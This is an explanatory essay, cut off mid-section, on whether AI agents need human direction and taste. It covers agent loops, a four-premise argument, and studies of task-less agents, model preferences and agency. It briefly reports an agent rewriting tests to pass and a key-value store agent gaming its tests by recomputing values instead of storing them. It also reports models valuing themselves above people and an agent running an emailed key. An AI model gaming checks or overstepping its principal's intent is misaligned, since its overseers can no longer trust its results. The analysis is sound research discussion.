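# Why AI agents are said to need a person for direction and taste

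## Agent loops and the claim that they need a person

An AI agent is an AI model with tools and instructions that takes many steps towards a goal without a person prompting each one. A chatbot answers a question and waits, while an agent can search files, run programs, edit documents and look at the results, sometimes for hours, before it reports back. Engineers use the word "agent" without implying that the system has purposes of its own.

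Many people who build agents or work with them daily believe a person still has to supply direction and taste. Direction means choosing what is worth doing, for whom, and when to change course or stop. Taste is the ability to tell better work from worse when no stated rule or test settles it. Software developers have argued about this openly because by early 2026 they were already handing agents long stretches of their work. Software work also provides clear examples of what an agent does alone and where a person steps in.

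### From prompt to finished change

A model by itself can only produce text. The harness is the ordinary software around it, which holds the agent's tools, instructions, memory, permissions and automatic checks. Raschka's *Components of A Coding Agent* describes the agent as the system that repeatedly calls the model inside some environment. When the model's output contains a request to run a command, the harness runs it and feeds the result back to the model.

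Anthropic, which makes the model Claude, follows one small task through this cycle in its developer documentation. A developer types "Fix the failing tests in auth.ts". That file holds code for logging users in, and the tests are short programs that check whether parts of that code give the expected results.

1. The harness sends the model the developer's sentence, together with standing instructions and a list of the available tools. The model answers with a request to run the tests. The harness runs them and returns the output: three failures.
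2. The model requests the contents of two files, the login code and its tests, and the harness supplies them.
3. The model requests an edit to the login code and then a second run of the tests. All three pass.
4. The model produces a sentence reporting that it has fixed the bug, with no further request for a tool. The harness treats the missing request as the end of the job and hands control back to the developer.

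In an agent loop, the agent acts, looks at the result and chooses its next action, and repeats this until a stopping condition holds. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this cycle in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. On every pass, the harness sends the model the whole conversation again, with the agent's latest request and its result added. An agent may make hundreds of requests before it answers, and a model can take in only so much text at once, so the harness eventually replaces the older material with a summary. Anthropic warns that specific instructions from early in the conversation may be lost when this happens. A developer who wants a rule to last has to keep it in a file that the harness sends every time.

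A verifier is an automatic check of whether a result passes, such as a test suite, a metric or a proof checker. In the login task, it is the test suite. The stopping condition is separate, and its simplest form is weak because the loop ends when the model stops calling tools, which in effect leaves it to the model to determine whether it has finished. Developers can also limit the number of passes or the amount spent. A limit of two passes would have stopped the login task before the edit.

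Developers can also have a different model judge whether the work is finished. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a developer can write a completion condition, and a second, smaller model checks it each time the working model stops. The second model returns "met", "not yet met" or "impossible". It doesn't run commands or open files, so it can judge only what the working model has put into the conversation. Anthropic therefore advises developers to name one measurable end state, say how the agent should prove it has reached it, and list whatever must not change. OpenAI gives much the same advice for Codex.

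Not every loop has a check of this kind. The programmer Geoffrey Huntley became known for a loop he named Ralph, a few lines of code that feed an agent the same prompt forever. *The Great Loops Debate* (2026), the AI Engineer conference's account of a panel discussion, points out that this code contains nothing to detect success, and Huntley himself says that a working system needs an outer controller to decide whether to go on. The check also doesn't have to be a measurement. In *The Coming Loop* (2026), the programmer Armin Ronacher observes that a harness only needs some signal good enough to drive another attempt, and that another model's opinion will often do.

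### Six layers of the same task

The login task involves more than the four steps in the loop, because somebody wanted the login to work and somebody will decide whether to keep the repair. The table divides the job into six layers, listed from top to bottom, that make up the stack. The principal is the person or body that the agent works for and whose goals count.

| Layer | What it settles | In the login task |
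|---|---|---|
| Ends | What the work is for, and whether it is worth doing | Customers should be able to log in to a product that someone thinks worth keeping |
| Specification | What the agent has to produce | The developer's one-sentence request and the existing tests |
| Plan | How to go about it | Run the tests, read both files, repair the code |
| Execution | The work itself | The edit to auth.ts |
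| Verification | Whether the result passes the automatic checks | The second run of the tests |
| Acceptance | Whether the principal takes the result | The developer adds the change to the product or sends it back |

The agent planned the work, carried it out and verified it. People had set the goals and the specification before the loop began, and the decision to accept the result comes after the loop ends.

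Verification and acceptance are easy to confuse, since a developer in a hurry may accept whatever passes. Osmani (2026), in *Human judgment doesn't leave the software factory. It relocates*, gives reasons to keep them separate. An agent that has to make a test pass can rewrite the test. In a hypothetical example, a developer asks for GitHub as a new way to log in, the screen has room for only three options, and the agent drops an old one that customers wanted. The checks can pass in both cases even though the result isn't what the principal wants, because tests are only a measurable proxy for that. Osmani's sample prompt for an agent tries to prevent this. It forbids changes to existing test assertions, asks for a list of the decisions that a human still needs to make, and tells the agent not to merge its work into the product.

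Deciding whether to accept an agent's work can also lead a person to ask for more. In Bolin's walkthrough, a user asks for a diagram of a program's architecture, the agent reports that it has added one, and the user replies that it is not bad but lacks the bike shed. The bike shed is a programmers' joke about trivial details, but the pattern is ordinary. No check had failed, and the user asked for the missing part only after seeing the diagram.

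People can move themselves further out of the loop than this. Anthropic's *Loop engineering* lists what a person can hand over at each stage: first the check, then the stopping condition, then the trigger that starts the work, and finally the prompt. At the last stage, an agent wakes every hour, looks for new bug reports and works until it has dealt with them all, with nobody present. Somebody has still decided that bug reports deserve answers and what counts as having dealt with one, and *Loop engineering* doesn't include those decisions among the things to hand over.

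### Steinberger's case

Peter Steinberger is enthusiastic about agents. In November 2025 he started OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on its owner's computer and takes instructions through messaging apps such as WhatsApp. He built much of it by talking to coding agents, running between four and ten at a time. Within three months, OpenClaw had 10,000 recorded changes from 600 contributors, by software developer Simon Willison's count, and Steinberger had announced that he was joining OpenAI.

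Steinberger made the claim in a February 2026 interview, published in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for OpenClaw*. He was discussing people who try to automate all of software development with an orchestrator, a program that hands out work to many agents. He said their approach "misses style, love, that human touch" and added, "I don't think you can automate that away so quickly."

His main reason is that his ideas for a product develop as he builds it. He compares full automation to the waterfall model of the 1970s, in which developers planned a whole system before they built it. He instead builds a very small version and plays with it to learn how it feels, which gives him new ideas. He says he could not have planned OpenClaw in his head and given the plan to an orchestrator.

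The history of OpenClaw that Steinberger tells earlier in the interview fits this. It began as an hour's work connecting WhatsApp to a coding agent. He added images because he liked sending screenshots. On a trip to Marrakesh he sent the agent a voice message without thinking, and though he had never equipped it to handle audio, it worked out how to transcribe the file and answered. That was when the project clicked for him. Later a contributor offered support for Discord, another messaging service, which did not fit a WhatsApp tool. Steinberger wondered whether he wanted it, but took it because it would let him show the agent to other people. He ended up with something different from what he set out to make, but this is one man's account of his own success, so it cannot show that a planned version would have failed.

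He also says that somebody must decide what not to build. When a single prompt can add any feature, adding one seems to have no downside, but problems come later, often without the developer noticing. So he asks whether a feature belongs in the core or in an optional plugin, and when to refuse one, even if he likes what a contributor has sent. By April 2026 the project had received close to 30,000 proposed changes. AI Engineer's *State of the Claw* (2026), a summary of a talk he gave that month, reports his worry that accepting such changes automatically can pull the product in conflicting directions, even though each may be plausible alone.

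OpenClaw also has small touches, such as joking greetings, one of which lists caffeine and willpower among the things it is built on. Steinberger told Fridman that an agent would not come up with that by itself. This is largely a claim about what an agent does unprompted. He also described the template files that give each new user's agent its personality. The first versions came out dry, so he asked his own agent to rewrite them with more of its character, and the result was good. He wrote none of the words himself, but he noticed that the first version was dull, asked for something else, and recognised the better one.

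He doesn't object to loops either. Osmani quotes his later advice to other programmers: "You should be designing loops that prompt your agents." He objects to the strongest version of what developers call a dark factory, a software project so fully automated that it could run with the lights off.

The computer scientist Andrew Ng (2026), in *Three Key Loops for Building Great Software*, reaches a similar conclusion but explains it differently. When he was building an app to help his daughter practise typing, the agent could work alone for about an hour, checking its progress in a web browser. Ng then looked at the app and changed his mind a few times about the visual design, the cat costumes his daughter could unlock as she learned, and how a grown-up would log in. Many people call this contribution taste, but Ng prefers to say that people have a "context advantage", meaning that they know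 more than the AI about the users and the setting in which the product has to work. He prefers this term because it suggests how to improve the AI. A developer can try to supply the knowledge it lacks, but it is much less clear how anyone would supply love.

### The argument in premises

Neither man sets his case out as a formal argument. Put together and tidied up, it has four premises.

1. Work is good or bad only by someone's standard.
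2. Current agents take that standard from people and do not set it.
3. The standard cannot be fully written down before work starts.
4. Agents judge unmeasured quality worse than the person whose standard it is.

Conclusion: a person must keep supplying direction and taste while the work goes on.

Premise 1 is a claim about value and doesn't depend on any facts about computers. A login page serves the customers who use it, the developers who maintain it and the company that pays for it, and they may want different things from it. Even a test suite records what somebody thought the code should do. If some work were good independently of anyone's standard, an agent could in principle aim at that goodness without consulting a principal.

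Under Premise 2, agents can still make many decisions. In the login task, the agent chose which files to read and how to repair the code, but the goal of making logins work came from the developer's request and existing tests. The word "current" limits the premise to today's systems, so a conclusion about all possible agents would need a stronger premise.

Premise 3 has a weaker and a stronger version. In the weaker version, the principal knows the standard, but writing all of it down would take too long. Ng says that even a developer with a clear vision has a lot of work to do in turning it into a specification. A longer document or a patient interview by the agent would help in that case. In the stronger version, the principal does not yet have the full standard. Steinberger says he acquires part of his by using what he has built, so no document written on the first day could contain that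 part. Ng leaves both possibilities open when he writes that a developer who has seen a first version might update "(or perhaps clarify)" the specification.

With the first three premises alone, a principal could still leave. The agent would fill the gaps in its incomplete standard with guesses, and if the guesses were good enough, the principal would not need to come back. Premise 4 rules that out. Ronacher's complaint that agents write overly defensive and complex code when he is not paying attention illustrates this premise. A good engineer would design the system so that a certain error could never arise, but the agent adds another patch to handle the error. Such code may pass every test and still be worse by Ronacher's standard, and he expects a loop to make things worse, since each pass can add another patch.

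Premise 4 compares the agent only with the person whose standard is in question, not with people in general. An agent might choose a better costume for the typing app than most adults would and still choose worse than Ng, who knows that his daughter loves cats. Ng and Steinberger give different reasons for the premise. If Ng is right, the premise stops holding once the agent knows what the principal knows. If Steinberger is right that style and love matter, an agent could have all the facts and still make something dull.

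The "must" in the conclusion is also conditional. A person must stay involved if the work is to be good by that person's standard. Somebody content with less can accept all four premises and still leave the agents to work alone. Greg Pstrucha, one of the doubters in the loops debate, lets agents build prototypes that he plans to throw away. When one looks promising, he reads the code, writes down what the team intends and begins a more careful version. The conclusion also doesn't specify how often a person must check the work, or at which layer. Ng says he checks at intervals ranging from tens of minutes to hours.

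### Three readings of the conclusion

People who say that agents need a person may be describing the systems they use today. Steinberger's "so quickly" suggests this, and Ng says the need lasts "so long as the human knows something the AI does not". On this reading, the conclusion is an empirical claim that can stop being true. It depends mostly on premises 2 and 4, and the way to test them is to watch what agents do when nobody steps in. In February 2026 Fridman introduced OpenClaw as running on models such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, and a failure of those models is weak evidence about their successors.

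A bolder speaker may mean that no agent, however capable, could do without a person. The argument then rests on premise 1, and premise 2 has to drop the word "current", because the claim is now that the standard can come only from people. Reports of dull templates and overcautious code don't support this reading, since they describe particular models and the claim is about every possible one. A better model wouldn't refute it either, because even a model that predicted its principal's verdicts perfectly would still take its standard from that person. But such a model would make the rest of the argument harder to defend, because the principal could be the source of the standard without having to keep supplying it.

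The conclusion can also be a claim about who ought to decide, whether or not the work would suffer otherwise. Premise 4 is then irrelevant, and the argument needs a premise about values that the original four do not contain, such as that people should understand and answer for what they release. Ronacher comes close to this premise. He wants to be able to explain under pressure what his software does without first asking a machine, and he ends by wondering how people can avoid abdicating their judgement in a future full of loops. An agent with better taste than his would not by itself give him what he wants, though he admits that he may no longer want it in a few years.

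## What agency means for current AI systems

Premise 2 is that current agents get the standard for their work from people instead of setting it themselves. Testing this premise requires some idea of what setting a standard would involve. The word "agency" doesn't help much by itself, because people use it for at least four abilities. The table defines each ability and gives a case that is hard to classify.

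| Kind of agency | What a system with it does | Hard case |
|---|---|---|
| Pursuing a given goal | Acts in ways that an observer can predict by assuming a goal | A thermostat |
| Starting without a prompt | Begins work though nobody has sent it a message | An agent that wakes on a timer |
| Having stable preferences | Ranks outcomes the same way on different occasions and in different words, and acts on the ranking | A model that ranks outcomes consistently but does no better work for the ones it ranks high |
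| Choosing its own ends | Sets what it is working for, endorses it and revises it for reasons | An agent that rewrites the file describing its purpose because its harness invites it to |

### Pursuing a given goal

The philosopher Daniel Dennett gave a permissive account of goals. In *The Intentional Stance* (1987), he argued that a system has beliefs and desires if observers can reliably predict its behavior by assuming that it has them and acts sensibly on them. Someone playing against a chess computer can't follow its calculations, but she can rule out moves that would throw away its queen by assuming that it is trying to win. On Dennett's view, if such predictions are reliable, the computer wants to win, and she doesn't need to find a separate desire inside it.

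A thermostat counts as an agent on this account, because one can predict its behaviour by supposing that it wants the room at 20 degrees and believes the room is colder. The supposition adds little, since one can predict the same behaviour from a wiring diagram. Dennett accepted this consequence and treated the difference between a thermostat and a person as a matter of degree.

Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, prefer to describe agency as a profile of seven capacities rather than on a single scale: representing the surroundings, having goals, attaching expected values to possible actions, choosing between those actions, planning and monitoring a sequence of steps, learning when results differ from expectations, and doing all this without outside control. A motion-sensitive light switch has almost none of them. A robot vacuum cleaner that maps a room and checks it for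 dust has enough to count as a very limited agent. The coding agent that repaired the login file has a fuller profile, since it read the relevant code, planned a repair and ran the tests again to check whether it had worked.

So premise 2 can't mean that current agents don't pursue goals. But a system can pursue a goal very well without having any say in what the goal is. Chai and Railton describe AlphaZero, a program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself. Its developers found that it improved as they removed human input, and it made moves nobody had taught it. The rules of chess still defined winning. Chai and Railton observe that people set the goals of most AI systems in a similar way, as when a passenger tells a driverless taxi where to go. They say this is true "for now", because nothing in the idea of agency requires goals to come from outside, and people and animals revise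 theirs.

### Starting without a prompt

A popular argument for the human role is that agents don't start work on their own. *The Human in the Loop*, a blog post by a programmer who built a website with two agents called Harry and Hermione, grants that models can reason at a high level but says that "agents need to be triggered". The programmer saw a screenshot of a design library and thought the site should switch to it, and Harry turned that one remark into 20 recorded changes. Every such chain of work began with a prompt, so on this argument a person originated it.

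A timer is enough to defeat the argument as it stands. OpenClaw, the agent that Steinberger built, has a "heartbeat" that wakes it on a schedule, whether or not anyone has written to it. Agents can also control the schedule themselves. In *OpenLife*, Masumori, Doi and colleagues (2026) set the waking interval for their agents at first and later let the agents change it. *The Human in the Loop* concedes that heartbeats and scheduled loops are possible, but doubts that they would lead to good results yet. That doubt is about how well agents judge, which premise 4 covers, and it would be just as strong if agents had always woken by themselves.

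An agent doesn't lack initiative merely because its actions have earlier causes, since all actions do. A defender might point out that somebody installed the timer, but that alone doesn't make the agent's work another person's choice. Alarm clocks, hunger and messages from employers prompt people to work every day without making their work someone else's choice.

A timer determines when an agent starts but almost nothing about what it should do next. In the hourly bug-report loop, a person decides that in advance with a standing instruction. Without such an instruction, an agent would need some other way to decide what is worth doing. Researchers have looked for one by starting agents without giving them a task.

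### Agents without a task

Szeider (2025), in *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, ran six models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI three times each, for ten cycles per run. At the end of each cycle, the harness restarted the model with the full history, including a note the model had just written to itself. The model could store memories and send messages to a human operator, who replied but didn't start conversations. The prompt included the sentence, "You have no external task and can do what you want."

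The agents found something to do in all 18 runs. In seven runs, the agent set itself a project. In one of these, OpenAI's o3 started from ant colonies and came up with "negative pheromones", which would mark paths to avoid. It turned the idea into an algorithm, wrote a simulation it could not run, and found four bugs by working through the code step by step. In four other runs, the agents experimented on themselves. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, predicted that it would start its next cycle by messaging the operator, but it started by reading its own notes. In the remaining seven runs, the agents turned to philosophy, mostly about their own nature. All six runs of o3 and GPT-5 produced projects, and all three runs of Claude Opus 4.1 produced philosophy.

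An agent without direction doesn't simply stop, and what it does instead depends a good deal on which model it runs on. Training seems to give models tendencies that show when instructions run out. These agents still had some direction, however. The same prompt described the agent as "designed for continuous exploration" and told it to choose what to explore, so an agent that explored was following instructions. The operator also supplied direction. The Gemini agent asked about its purpose early on and based its principles on the answer, and one Opus agent took its closing theme from the operator's remark about being mortal.

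The consistency of the runs is also weaker evidence than it looks. Szeider ran most of the models with very little randomness in their output, which makes repeated runs from the same prompt more alike. Low randomness can't fully explain the consistency, because xAI's Grok 4 ran with the randomness set to zero and still did something different each time. A more serious limit is that the agents didn't have to give anything up or deal with competing demands, so the runs don't show whether any of them would have stuck to a project that had become difficult.

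In OpenLife, a longer and messier experiment, Masumori and colleagues put six agents on the open internet for about twelve weeks with no assigned task. Each agent drew on a budget as it ran and would stop when the budget ran out. One agent composed more than a thousand pieces of music. Another, called sami, collected its essays into a book and sold a copy to a stranger for $5. When the agents worked alone, their writing grew less alike, but they continued to sound alike in conversation.

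For the first weeks, however, the agents mostly answered messages. The prompt they inherited from OpenClaw described each of them as a personal assistant and included the line "You have no independent goals". In late April the researchers removed that wording and described the agents as artificial life living in the real world. They also changed the labels "Assistant" and "User" to "Self" and "Other" in the transcripts that the agents read. The share of the agents' messages that they sent without having received one in the previous 15 minutes then rose steeply.

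Masumori and colleagues made other changes during the run and say they cannot separate the effects of these changes. Even if the new wording caused the whole rise, the old prompt may have suppressed an existing tendency, or the new one may have replaced the role of an assistant with that of a living thing, which any model's training data describes at length. In either case, a few sentences written by people strongly influenced how much the agents did on their own initiative.

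The agents were also poor at finding useful things to do for themselves. Masumori and colleagues report that a model which competently solves the problems it is given is "markedly weaker" at finding the problems whose solution would keep it running. No agent earned enough to support itself, and from May the researchers gave each one an allowance of $15 a day. They attribute the failure partly to websites that require phone numbers and proof of being human, but the agents were also partly responsible. For example, sami built a small game largely because a stranger on a forum had asked for one.

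Agents with assigned tasks have sometimes exceeded their instructions, which shows initiative but doesn't mean that anyone had authorised the ends they pursued.

### Who wrote the posts on Moltbook

The best-known evidence that agents have aims of their own came from Moltbook, a forum for agents that opened on 28 January 2026. Within days, accounts were debating their own consciousness, announcing a religion called Crustafarianism and publishing manifestos against humanity. The site was supposed to exclude people, but a security failure let anyone post as any agent.

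Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, tried to distinguish autonomous accounts from human-influenced ones by the timing of their posts. An OpenClaw agent typically wakes every few hours, so its posts should be fairly evenly spaced, while a person telling it to post will interrupt that pattern. Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between an account's posts by their average length, so a higher score means more erratic posting. Of 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, Li classified the 15.3% that scored below 0.5 as autonomous, the 54.8% that scored above 1 as human-influenced, and the rest as unclear.

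Li also looked for the first post on each of six themes that had attracted press coverage. None came from a clearly regular account. The talk of consciousness and the Crustafarian religion both began with irregular accounts. The agents' habit of writing about "my human" came from Moltbook's own instructions, which suggested that they share something they had helped their human with.

Irregular posting doesn't prove that an account has a human author, though. *Form Without Function* (2026) classes 99 of 100 of the forum's most active accounts as irregular. One of those 99 performed 58,995 actions with a typical gap of 0.012 seconds, which no person could manage by hand. That analysis includes comments and Li's measure does not, so the two don't conflict directly. But *Autoreflection* (Lewis, 2026) lists ordinary reasons why an automatic account might post unevenly, including replies to mentions,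 retries after errors and a closed laptop.

Li checked the method mainly by using a 44-hour shutdown, after which every account needed new credentials. Irregular accounts made up 87.7% of those that posted in the first six hours after the restart, compared with 36.9% overall, and Li infers that accounts run by people came back first. But Li also explains a surge of regular accounts over the next few days by their not needing manual reconnection, and both explanations can't be right. The percentages are therefore rough, although the finding about the famous posts is good reason not to treat those posts as the agents' own idea.

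Some accounts were certainly automatic. Lewis studied three that posted faster than any person could write. One of them, eudaemon_0, posted 6,224 comments in eleven days. Two of these, each more than 700 characters long, appeared less than a thousandth of a second apart. The account wrote mostly about security and kept to the subject for days. It also applied the idea of *isnad*, the chain of narrators by which Islamic scholars authenticate a saying of the Prophet, to the question of which software an agent should trust. When another account announced that eudaemon_0 had joined its movement, eudaemon_0 denied it six minutes later.

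People had a large part in what those comments were about, even though nobody typed them. The agent's job was to build a security tool for its user. It had picked up the vocabulary of *isnad* from AI-Noon, an agent that worked for a Muslim household and had Sufi teachings and prayer reminders in its harness. *When Agents Talk* (2026) concludes more generally that files written by people determine what a Moltbook agent believes, how it communicates and which topics it takes up, though some owners give their agents more latitude than others.

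That conclusion is a little too strong, because OpenClaw agents can edit the files that describe them, though people again invite them to do so. Lewis quotes the standard opening of the file that sets an agent's character, "You're not a chatbot. You're becoming someone." Lewis thinks the reflective tone of many posts comes more from lines like this than from the models' training text.

### Stable preferences

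A preference is a disposition to rank outcomes and choose accordingly. If a model has preferences of its own, they should stay the same when the question is reworded and have some effect on what the model does even when nobody asks about them.

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, gave 23 models pairs of outcomes and asked which they would prefer. The outcomes came from a list of 500, including receiving a pet parrot and AI systems gaining the right to own property. The researchers put the questions repeatedly, with the options in both orders, and recorded how often a model picked each one. They then looked for a set of scores that would predict the answers. Each outcome x gets an average score μ(x) and a spread σ(x), and the probability that the model prefers x to y is

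P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ(x)² + σ(y)²) )

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns a gap of zero between two scores into a probability of one half and a wide gap into near certainty. If one set of scores fits a model's answers well, its preferences are coherent. Preferences were more coherent in larger models. In the largest, the probability of a cycle, where a model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, was below 1%. Developers would hardly have asked for some of the rankings, and in some cases a model valued itself above people.

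These scores come from averages over many answers, and a single answer can still depend on how the question is asked. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) describes one way to test this, which is to present a choice between two treatment programmes, one of which saves 100 people, and describe the same programme differently. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) review earlier studies in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* and report that models' judgements are sensitive to wording, the order of the options and the method of asking.

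Chawla and colleagues found evidence against the usual explanation for such variation, that it is noise around one underlying ranking. They tested seven models whose weights are public, asking them to compare jokes, people in a moral dilemma about a runaway car, the populations of cities and the half-lives of isotopes. Suppose a model has one ranking, with the same kind of noise on every item. If it picks A over B at least half the time, and B over C at least half the time, it should pick A over C at least as often as the higher of those two rates. The models broke this rule far more than chance allows, even when the researchers held the wording and the order fixed. For example, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b would sacrifice a male athlete before a male executive, the executive before an old woman, and the old woman before the athlete.

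Chawla and colleagues suggest that a model contains several consistent rankings and uses one or another each time it answers. They estimate that Google's Gemma 4 31B needed only one ranking for the moral dilemmas but about three for the jokes. This is a better description than plain noise, but the rankings aren't necessarily rival sets of values. Some models needed three or more to compare the populations of American cities, which is a matter of fact, so confusion is the likelier cause there.

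The result also doesn't overturn *Utility Engineering*. The formula that Mazeika and colleagues used lets the spread differ from one outcome to another, and scores of that kind can break the rule, though they can't produce a cycle like the one with the athlete. The models that Chawla and colleagues tested were also fairly small, and Mazeika and colleagues had found that coherence increases with size. The fair reading is that larger models give largely consistent answers to questions of this form.

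*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) tested whether the answers matter to anything else. Zhou and Ackerman first repeated the earlier measurement with seven newer models and got a similar result, with scores that predicted 94.4% of the choices not used for fitting. They then had each model write essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations for an imaginary competition. If a piece won, a sponsor would fund an outcome that the model had ranked either high or low. A panel of other models compared the pieces without knowing whether each was written for a high-ranked or low-ranked outcome.

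The pieces written for a preferred outcome won 51.2% of the time, which is no better than chance. The models could have done better, since simply urging them to do well produced the better piece in 76.8% of comparisons. But when the prize money would go to a plainly harmful cause, their work got worse and won only 40.5% of comparisons with pieces whose prompt named no cause. Zhou and Ackerman had picked causes that developers had probably trained the models to oppose, so the values that affected the work were probably ones people had deliberately given the models.

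Zhou and Ackerman's experiment with imaginary prizes shows that a model can have a consistent ranking of outcomes that doesn't motivate it to do anything. People usually mean much more than this by caring about an outcome. However, one experiment can't show that models' preferences never affect what they do, and Zhou and Ackerman mention work by Slama and colleagues in which preferences predicted the advice that models gave about donations and the requests that they refused.

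Models are also inconsistent about other people's preferences. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026), six models read an account of what a person wanted in a flight, a flat or a hotel, then put values on particular offers. The values depended on the type of question the researchers asked. An agent that takes its standard from a person may therefore infer a slightly different standard each time it checks.

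### Choosing one's own ends

Two philosophers have given influential accounts of what more is needed. In "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person" (1971), Harry Frankfurt compared two drug addicts who both want the drug and also want to stay off it. One of them wants the second desire to win and feels defeated when it doesn't. The other, whom Frankfurt called a wanton, follows whichever desire is stronger. He may be clever about satisfying his desires, but he has no view about which of them should move him.

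Michael Bratman, in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), added an account of how people keep to their plans over time. A person who decides to write a novel doesn't reconsider the decision every morning. She fills in the details as she goes, turns down things that would get in the way and gives up the plan only if she finds a good enough reason. Together, the two accounts suggest that an agent chooses its ends if it adopts them, wants to be the kind of agent that acts on them, holds to them under pressure and can revise them for reasons.

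OpenLife is the hardest case for the view that no current system does this. Its agents keep written files on how to act and who they are, and read them each time they wake. Other processes in the harness propose changes based on recent experience, and the agent can adopt or ignore them. In the early weeks, one agent, sami, woke every five minutes and spent most of its budget going back to sleep. After the researchers lengthened the interval, sami took its name and rewrote its file around a message to "the next self who wakes up". Such a file functions partly as a plan in Bratman's sense, because it carries an intention across a gap in memory.

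But sami did not choose the goal that this revision served. The researchers had built the system around survival, given it a budget that could run out, and included a process for proposing new self-descriptions. Masumori and colleagues don't treat the episode as proof of a stable identity, and they claim only partial autonomy for the system as a whole.

A defender of the agents can reasonably reply that nobody chooses to care about survival. Evolution gave people that concern, and parents and schools gave them many of their other values. Lewis points to a tradition in psychology, going back to Lev Vygotsky, which holds that children acquire a sense of "I" because other people name them, address them and hold them to account before they have one. If values acquired from others did not count as a person's own, no one would have values of their own, so training should be no worse a source of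 values than upbringing.

This seems right as an argument about where values come from, so the fact that people trained a model isn't enough to establish premise 2. Developers have more control over a model's values than parents have over a child's, but the difference is one of degree. Developers choose what to reward and can retrain a model whose values they dislike, and Mazeika and colleagues did shift a model's political preferences towards those of a citizen assembly. However, the same researchers also found values that nobody had intended to teach, which suggests the difference is smaller than it appears.

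The argument doesn't establish that current models have made their values their own. People do that partly by living with their values for years, finding that two of them conflict and giving one up, even though doing so sometimes hurts them. A model can write that it rejects a rule or endorses a purpose, but the studies so far give little reason to think it would still act on that statement a month later under a different prompt. The best evidence that models have made some values their own is the reluctance to work for harmful causes. On the upbringing view, it doesn't matter that developers instilled this reluctance, and if it held up across prompts and tasks, even when it interfered with the model's other aims, it would begin to look like a commitment.

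### Whether agency is a property of the system at all

All of this treats agency as something a system has or lacks. Timaite and Castelle, in *Agents without Agency*, think this is a mistake. They draw on sociology and anthropology, where many scholars regard agency as a status that people grant one another. Agency in this sense involves both flexibility and accountability. Flexibility is the ability to control and design one's behaviour and to anticipate how others will react. Accountability means that others praise or blame an agent for what it does and recognise its right or duty to do it. Timaite and Castelle find that definitions of agents in AI research nearly always include flexibility and leave out accountability.

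A dispute at Wikipedia in early 2026 fits their account well. The site's editors blocked an agent called Tom that had written articles there. On its blog, which Lewis quotes, Tom complained that the editors asked less about the edits than about whether a human was behind them and who that was. Tom also insisted that it had chosen the articles itself. But the editors wanted somebody who could answer for the work, and Tom could not do that, however much initiative it had shown.

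Timaite and Castelle also raise a political concern that a company may be able to shift blame for harm onto its product by persuading the public that the product is an agent. They note that blaming a current model would be pointless, since it doesn't go on learning after its training. That is less true of agents that keep written memories, because criticism can change what they do next even though the model stays the same. In OpenLife, an agent called liv accepted a password-like key from an unsolicited email and ran a command with it before checking the sender. Afterwards, the agents began recording how far they trusted each contact.

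Timaite and Castelle's theory is strongest on who is responsible. It is less useful for working out where a standard came from, which has an answer whether or not anyone grants the agent a status. The instruction to repair the login file came from the developer, and would have done so even if a court had declared the agent a legal person. Timaite and Castelle do establish that for other people to accept ends, whoever sets them must have the standing to do so. You can't tell whether a model has that standing by testing the model by itself.

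The philosopher SJ Beard raises a different doubt. Beard thinks agency is not a natural kind, which is a category that reflects how the world is rather than one people have built to suit their purposes. The concept is a useful summary of many facts about how something makes decisions, and it works well when applied to people because those facts usually occur together in them. In an AI system, some of those facts may hold without the others, and the summary can then mislead.

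Beard is especially wary of the idea that a real agent must have one consistent ranking of everything. The traditional argument is that someone with cyclical preferences will pay to swap A for B, B for C and C for A, and end up with what they started with but less money. But someone with no preference between being a good writer and being a good lawyer can avoid this loss by refusing to swap her career for anything that isn't clearly better. If Beard is right, neither the untidy rankings that Chawla and colleagues found nor the tidy ones in *Utility Engineering* settle whether models have preferences of their own. It makes more sense to assess each ability separately, as in the table, than to ask whether a system is "really" an agent.

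### What premise 2 can deny

Current agents pursue goals and can start work without a prompt, so premise 2 is false if it means that they can't do these things. Claiming that they have no preferences is also risky, since large models rank outcomes with some consistency. On the evidence up to late 2026, two narrower claims are defensible: that these rankings don't reliably govern the work agents do, and that agents don't choose their own ends in the sense that Frankfurt and Bratman had in mind. The argument for human direction depends on the second claim, which is a judgement based on a handful of studies. The models in those studies were older or smaller than the best ones available by December 2026.

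Premise 2, that agents do not set the standard for their work, is also slightly inaccurate, because they fill in parts of that standard. Ronacher's instructions did not say how defensive the code should be, so his agents followed habits from training and wrote overly defensive code. They were working to a standard that he had not given them and did not agree with. A more accurate premise would be that current agents fill gaps in the standard by default but have no settled goals of their own by which to judge the result.

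If a future agent did have such ends, premise 2 would be false, but its principal would still need to stay involved, because the agent's own standard might differ from the principal's. For example, if the agent had strong preferences about cat costumes, Ng would have even more reason to look at the typing app. Whose preferences ought to count is a separate question.

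## Why instructions given in advance leave decisions open

Premise 3 is that nobody can fully write down the standard for a piece of work before the work starts. If a principal could, it would hardly matter that agents don't choose their own ends, because she could hand over complete instructions and come back for the finished product.

Instructions given in advance leave decisions open for at least three reasons. The person giving them may know things she hasn't said, a case may come up that nobody thought of, or she may have no preference about some part of the work until she sees it. Questions at the start can bring out what she already knows, but an unforeseen case has to be decided when it arises, and someone without a preference needs to see something before she can form one. Even then, the agent shouldn't necessarily ask her, because it might guess well and she might answer badly.

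### What the principal knows and hasn't said

A key-value store is a simple database that saves a value under a name and returns it on request. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had to make a key-value store faster. Its version ran about six times as fast and passed every correctness test, but it didn't store the values. The test values came from a predictable generator, so the program kept only the generator's starting number and recomputed each value when a test requested it. Krentsel and colleagues admit that their instructions never said a store must keep whatever its users put in, a requirement few people would think to write down.

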